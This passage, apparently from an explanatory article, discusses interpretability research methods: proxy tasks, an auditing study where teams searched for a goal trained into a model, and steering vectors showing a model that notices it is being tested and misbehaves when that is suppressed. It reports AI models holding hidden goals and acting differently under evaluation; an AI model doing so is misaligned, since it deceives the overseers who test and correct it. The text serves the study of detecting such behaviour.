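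Even a well-designed proxy can allow shortcuts. In one study, researchers trained a hidden goal into a model and asked other teams to find it. Google DeepMind praises the study, but points out that the teams received a dataset containing some obviously suspicious training documents. Some teams' solutions amounted to an elaborate search of the dataset, an approach that might not work on a model that had developed a hidden goal by itself.

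Jack Lindsey, whose Anthropic team did the work on Sonnet 4.5, uses objective tasks mainly as a final check. Several steering vectors stopped the model from mentioning that it was in a test, but didn't bring out the misbehaviour that other vectors revealed. A team that measured only whether the model mentioned tests could have stopped too early. Choosing whichever vector produced the most misbehaviour would also have been a mistake, because the aim was to find out how much the model misbehaved.

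Google DeepMind advises researchers to keep asking how a proxy could differ from the real goal, to test their methods on different data, and to replace a proxy that no longer tracks the goal. If no good proxy exists, the team usually prefers to wait. For example, future models may reason in lists of numbers instead of words. The team considers detecting deception in such models extremely important, but finds the problem hard to study productively now because it doesn't know what these models will look like.

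Waiting makes sense if researchers can study such models before they become dangerous. The team expects the first truly dangerous systems to be fairly similar to current language models, in which case much of today's practice should carry over. If the team is wrong, it may have postponed the most important problems.

Barez and colleagues list proxy fidelity among the field's open problems. They also describe how a method that has passed its tests can fail in use. For example, steering vectors often work less well on tasks that differ from those used to create them, and the system doesn't report an error when a vector stops working.
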